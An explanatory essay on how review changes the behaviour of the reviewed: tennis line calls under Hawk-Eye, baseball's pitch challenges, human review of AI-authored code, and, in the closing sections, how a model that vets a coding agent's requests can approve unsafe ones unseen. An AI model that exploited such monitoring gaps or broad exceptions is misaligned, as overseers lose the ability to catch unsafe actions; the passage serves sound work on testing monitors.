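Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards, at 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The Hawk-Eye data give the position of every bounce but not the official's call, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, an official must have treated it as in. Separate records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. To check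 their method, the researchers watched video of 43 matches and found that it had assigned 136 of the 144 challenges to the right point.

A tennis official's mistake is harder to correct when it stops play than when it lets play continue. If she lets play continue after a ball lands out, a successful challenge usually settles who won the point. If she calls a good ball out, the rally stops and can't be resumed from where it was. The chair umpire must then judge whether the call hindered play and either award the point or order a replay, and the players may dispute that decision.

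After challenges began, officials called more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points. Both estimates adjust for differences in ball speed, score, round and level of tournament.

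The shift itself is better established than either number. Calls at the same tournament may resemble each other, so the 474,000 bounces from 35 tournaments provide much less information than the same number of independent bounces would. In a test that allows for this, a change as large as the 8.6 points would occur about 5% of the time if review had no effect, and one as large as the 4.1 points about 26% of the time. Errors just outside the line rose by 14.5 points relative to errors in the 40 millimetres inside it, and a contrast that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among events observed in both periods, the contrast was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant.

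Tournaments were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else could have changed at the same time. But shots landed in similar places at similar speeds in both periods, and a leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Calls within matches also suggest that Hawk-Eye affected officials' decisions. Officials called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and fewer after it reversed an "in" call. The reaction to a reversed "out" call was about 9 points stronger, which fits the idea that officials particularly want to avoid wrongly stopping a rally.

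### Did officials become careless?

Officials who know that a machine will correct them could make less effort, as the fact-checkers did when they saw a confident AI estimate. Almog and colleagues found no evidence that tennis officials became less accurate overall. For balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, officials made mistakes on about 14% of calls before review was introduced. The rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but that difference is too uncertain to count as an improvement. Tennis officials have less opportunity to rely on the machine than the fact-checkers had, because they must decide before seeing its answer, and thousands of spectators see their mistakes.

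The average combines different results for different kinds of shot. Error rates fell by about 2.3 points on shots during rallies and stayed the same on serves, which travel almost twice as fast. On serves within 20 millimetres of the line, error rates rose by 7.3 points. One possible explanation is that extra attention helps officials see slower balls but not fast serves, so on the closest serves only their new preference for calling "in" affects the error rate.

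Earlier versions of the study put more weight on a fall in total mistakes. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported that review had cut officials' mistakes by 8%. The November 2026 version gives about the same estimate, a fall of 1.1 points or roughly 8% of the earlier error rate, but treats it as inconclusive. Its main finding is the change in the kind of mistake officials make.

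### What the officials' response is worth

The formula for the value of a review assumed that review doesn't change the agent's error rate. A tournament that used it to decide whether to buy Hawk-Eye would multiply the number of mistakes officials made before review by the share that review corrects. This gives the wrong answer if review changes how officials call the lines. The table, based on figures from Almog and colleagues, shows mistakes per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line.

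| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Mistakes that would remain if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Officials' mistakes with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes that did remain | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Hawk-Eye review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. Hawk-Eye is nearly always right, but it corrected only 28% of mistakes overall because players left most of them unchallenged.

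If officials had made calls as they did before review was introduced, review would have prevented 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls. Mistakes actually fell by 4.9 per 100 calls. If all mistakes do equal harm and correcting them costs nothing, the tournament can therefore justify spending about 32% more on Hawk-Eye than it could based on the 3.7 figure.

Whether the simple calculation overstates or understates the value of review depends on which mistakes matter more. The officials' response leaves about 0.4 more balls wrongly called in and 1.6 fewer wrongly called out. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the extra mistakes outweigh the ones avoided, and the calculation overstates the value of review.

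In 2007, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, and Almog and colleagues assume 625 close calls in that time. If a mistaken "out" call did $400 of harm and a mistaken "in" call did $4,000, the system's benefit would be about $52,000 before counting the officials' response to it, which would justify paying $50,000. Counting that response reduces the benefit to about $46,000, so the tournament shouldn't buy the system at that price.

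Review can also be worthwhile even if repairing a mistake always does as much harm as leaving it. The tournament would still gain something, because officials made 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls in the first place.

However, these figures are raw averages that don't adjust for differences between matches, and the 32% depends on a fall in total mistakes that the study treats as inconclusive. If mistaken "in" calls had risen by the same amount but total mistakes had not changed, the 32% would fall to about 2%. The data are better evidence for the general lesson, that a principal can misjudge a review system by ignoring the agent's response, than for any particular correction.

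### Baseball's challenge system

Baseball's system also lets the people affected by a call decide whether to seek a review. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. Lee and colleagues used data on 4.1 million pitches to compare umpires' calls in 2026 with the trend over the previous eleven seasons. They measured where umpires drew the line between balls and strikes, and how sharply they separated pitches on either side of it.

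Umpires called a strike zone closer to the automated zone than the trend predicted. The sharpness of their judgement mostly followed its earlier trend. The table shows mistakes near the edge for three kinds of pitch, all measured against the 2026 zone.

| Pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
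| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

As in tennis, the main change was in what umpires did when they were unsure. They called fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, but with changeups they also called more balls on pitches inside it. If they had only become better at seeing where the ball went, both kinds of mistake should have become less common.

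The cause is less clear than in tennis, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone along with the challenges. Umpires before 2026 were not trying to apply the new zone, so some of the "mistakes" in the earlier columns were correct calls under the old rules. Lee and colleagues adjust for the change in definition when they estimate where umpires drew the line, but every umpire faced the new zone and challenges at the same time, so no comparison group can separate the two effects.

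The effects of single reversals are easier to isolate. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a wider strike zone on that edge for the rest of the game than they did in games where it had upheld a similar call. The evidence that they narrowed the zone after a strike was changed to a ball is weaker. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. A principal who wants to train her agent through reversals may therefore need more than a handful of them.

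According to Almog and colleagues, a third study, *Avoiding Being Caught* by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues (2026), shows that uneven pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold within a game.

Lee and colleagues also found that umpires treated players more equally in 2026. In earlier seasons, batters with several All-Star selections generally faced a smaller strike zone than other batters, which helped them avoid strikes. That gap narrowed in 2026. But the count of balls and strikes still influenced umpires, who called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, as they had before.

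### Mistakes that nobody challenges

A system that relies on challenges corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices and thinks worth contesting. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and a challenge was available, batters challenged about 19% to 30% of the time, and the pitcher and catcher about 31% to 65%. Players cannot see exactly where the pitch crossed, and their challenges followed the clues available to them more closely than the size of the error. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference.

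Players also have to judge which calls matter. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) contrasts two first-inning calls. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals did not challenge a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base, although public tracking data placed the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat with nobody on base, when much less depended on the call.

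*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that catchers were far more successful than batters over the whole season. The Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Some teams therefore did much better than others with the same umpires and cameras. This problem is more serious in courts, because people differ in their ability to recognise a wrong decision and to pay for an appeal.

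The league could have avoided missed challenges by letting the cameras call every pitch, as South Korea's league has done since 2024. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports a league survey from 2024 in which 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone, and 23% full automation. A principal may reasonably accept more errors to keep a way of deciding that people value, but a calculation based only on accuracy leaves that value out.

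### When review becomes the bottleneck

Tennis and baseball officials make a steady number of calls, and a machine can review them without tiring. At software companies, AI tools produce more code, but people still have to read it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one such company, studied by He and colleagues, set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

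In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates how much there was to read. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

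Changes labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, He and colleagues found when they compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. They may have involved harder work, so AI authorship itself might not have caused the delay.

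According to the study, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed essentially flat despite the added load, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. Neither figure can establish that review was as good as before.

The merge rate measures how often a change passes review, and the review had become easier to pass. If reviewers approved everything, the rate would be close to 100% whatever the quality of the code. The study also reports that the rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. That rise could mean worse code or stricter review, or developers may have abandoned more changes because AI made them easy to start.

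Reverts happen after the merge, so they depend less directly on the reviewer's leniency, but the revert rate still excludes mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious mistake and developers notice and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If weaker review raises the share with mistakes to 6%, but developers who no longer read each other's code notice only a third of them, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of merged changes with an unnoticed mistake has doubled from 2% to 4%.

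He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But bug fixes per developer grew to about 2.6 times their earlier level as AI use increased, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. No records link each fix to its cause, so the researchers can't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old defects or repairing new ones.

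The flat rates therefore rule out some disasters but don't show how often the reviewers catch problems. The company could estimate this by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of approved changes, including changes that only an AI system had reviewed. It would need to draw the sample before anyone knew which changes had caused trouble, and give the engineers enough time to read each change carefully.

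### Approval rates for coding agents

Approval rates for a coding agent's requests are as ambiguous as reversal rates. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the model that reviews Codex's requests approved 99% of them. The rate would be the same if 1% of requests were unsafe and the reviewer stopped them all, or if 5% were unsafe and it stopped a fifth of those. In the second case, about 4% of the approved requests would be unsafe.

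When the reviewer is a person, the approval rate also leaves out commands covered by a standing exception, like those some Codex users wrote, because those commands never reach the user as requests. A user who writes a broad exception for routine commands and considers the remaining requests carefully may have a lower approval rate than one who clicks "yes" to everything, but the rate doesn't measure what the exception lets through.

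A developer would learn more from planted errors than from the approval rate. Both unsafe requests and unusual but safe ones can be planted in a test environment, where a wrong approval does no harm.
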